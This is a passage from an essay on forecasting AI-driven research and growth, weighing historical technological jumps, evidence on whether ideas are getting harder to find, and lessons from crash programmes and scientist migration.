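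The Industrial Revolution involved many more connected changes, which is why Besiroglu objects to calling it a "horsepower explosion". James Watt had the idea for a much more efficient steam engine in 1765, but nobody could make a large cylinder accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston. In 1774 John Wilkinson invented a machine for boring cannon that could also bore accurate cylinders, and Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, coal provided the heat to make iron, and iron went into more engines and eventually into railways that carried the coal.

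Steam power had little effect on the economy for a long time. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Someone in 1776 who perfectly understood the mechanism of Watt's steam engine would still have had little idea when, or how much, Britain would grow richer.

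### How common are sudden jumps?

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often technology advances suddenly. The research group AI Impacts tried to be more systematic in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. The researchers extended each trend forward and measured how many years early an advance had come. If a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, they counted the jump as 100 years of progress.

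They found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in New York
- the Paris Gun, a giant German gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
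- a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate, that increase would have taken more than 5,000 years, and AI Impacts puts it at about 7,000. But developing the weapons took six and a half years and an enormous industrial effort. A sudden jump in what a technology can do can therefore follow a long period of building, and doesn't show that one clever idea brought it about overnight.

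Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far without stopping. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Something similar might happen when AI takes over the last step that people still do in a research project.

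The jumps also tended to be in less important qualities. Ship size and building height jumped more often than measures of how well something did its job. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Penicillin transformed medicine, yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier, much more unpleasant drug already worked fairly well.

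About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts warns that this is only a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found a "big" jump in 12. It guesses that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. The two surveys counted different things, so the true figure could lie outside this range, but the gap gives some idea of how much the result depends on which cases are included.

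Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

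Forecasts of rapid progress from millions of artificial researchers depend on what each extra researcher achieves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by treating growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 20,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen twentyfold. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell eighteenfold for computer chips, and they also studied crops, medicine and the whole American economy. Crop yields grew steadily by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on improving them grew sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. They concluded that the United States has to double its research every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

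The last figure gives a rough value for r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles once. At 1.5% growth a year, productivity takes about 47 years to double. Research doubles about 3.6 times in that period, so r is about 0.3, compared with about 5 for chips. If artificial researchers multiplied only as fast as the productivity of the whole economy, an r of 0.3 would make growth slow down rather than explode. The calculation leaves out using the extra output to buy more chips and run more artificial researchers on them, which is central to Besiroglu and Erdil's case for rapid growth.

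Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because by 2014 chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast with only 18 times as many researchers. Guzey and colleagues also point out that the original study measures medical progress in years of life saved, not in percentages, so its results for chips and medicine aren't comparable.

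Critics are right that the word "ideas" in the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" claims more than the paper measures. Bloom and colleagues wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about percentage growth, so that is the relevant measure. If progress at a constant percentage rate requires ever more research, a forecaster has to account for that, whatever we call what researchers find.

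A more recent reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), agrees that growth has become harder to achieve but denies that a shortage of ideas is the reason. It followed patents by American companies over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research have risen on average, while companies grow less for a given growth in patents. Breakthrough patents per research dollar have also roughly tripled since 1977, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, Asterisk's account of the study, which suggests that companies aren't just patenting smaller inventions. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This measure excludes many trivial inventions, but it could also include patents on a fashionable topic that many companies soon copy.

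Asterisk's explanation is that in some markets better companies fail to take customers from worse ones, though it acknowledges that nobody knows quite why. If that explanation is right, artificial researchers might produce many inventions that companies are slow to use, which would support forecasts of rapid discovery but weaken forecasts of rapid economic growth. If Bloom and colleagues' interpretation is right, making those discoveries will also require more and more researchers.

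### What the pattern can support

Resources seem to speed up work most once people have a workable principle. Resources helped aircraft makers from the start and bomb designers from about 1942, but they didn't bring a quick cure for cancer. The hydrogen bomb and imatinib each took many years to reach the decisive idea, then only a few more to finish.

One difficulty with this rule is that people often decide afterwards whether a principle was workable. In 1942 no one had produced more than tiny amounts of plutonium, and in 1944 scientists discovered that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work. They had to develop another, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. If that had failed too, historians might now say that the project started before anyone understood the problem. To be useful for forecasting, the rule needs judgements made before the outcome,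 such as the biologist Sol Spiegelman's in the debate over the cancer campaign, which he compared to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. But experts can also be wrong in advance, as Bhabha was about fusion.

The choice of cases also favours the rule, because people remember successes like the atomic bomb better than failures. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers knew how to build reactors and planes, but they never got a plane to fly on nuclear power, partly because the shielding needed to protect the crew was so heavy. If there were twenty such failures for every Manhattan Project, a known principle and plenty of money would be a poor reason to expect success. The real proportion is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of crash programmes.

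The most serious limitation is that none of these cases involved a large increase in the number or speed of minds while everything else stayed the same. The Manhattan Project gained scientists, builders, money and political priority together, so we can't infer from it what more scientists alone would have achieved.

Migration comes closer to such a test, and two well-known studies found different effects. The economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American inventors' patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran reported in 2012 that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same specialities emigrated following the Soviet Union's collapse, and found no evidence that the total amount of mathematics had greatly increased. The chemists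 had brought new knowledge into an industry that could expand, but universities had not created many more jobs for mathematicians, so the newcomers partly displaced the people already there. Copies of an AI system may compete for chips and laboratories much as the mathematicians competed for jobs.

Sceptics can reasonably say that in the fast cases most of the effort was physical, and that in the slow ones even very able people took decades to find what they were missing. Defenders can reply that a few thousand human researchers are no guide to what several million fast AI researchers would do, especially if what's missing is an idea. They can add that the only large improvement in the quality of minds came when humans evolved, and that it eventually changed the planet. But people with roughly modern brains lived for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed. An AI system would start with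 everything people have written since then, so it should need far less time, but the two sides disagree about how much less.

The company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease is probably closer to cancer researchers in 1971 than to bomb designers in 1942. By 2023 American regulators had approved lecanemab, a drug that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, but it slowed patients' decline by only about 27% over eighteen months. Researchers still disagree about how far amyloid causes the disease. If the company's system discovered the cause, the final stage might go quickly, as it did with imatinib. But doctors could see within weeks that imatinib was restoring patients' blood counts, while memory loss takes much longer to measure.
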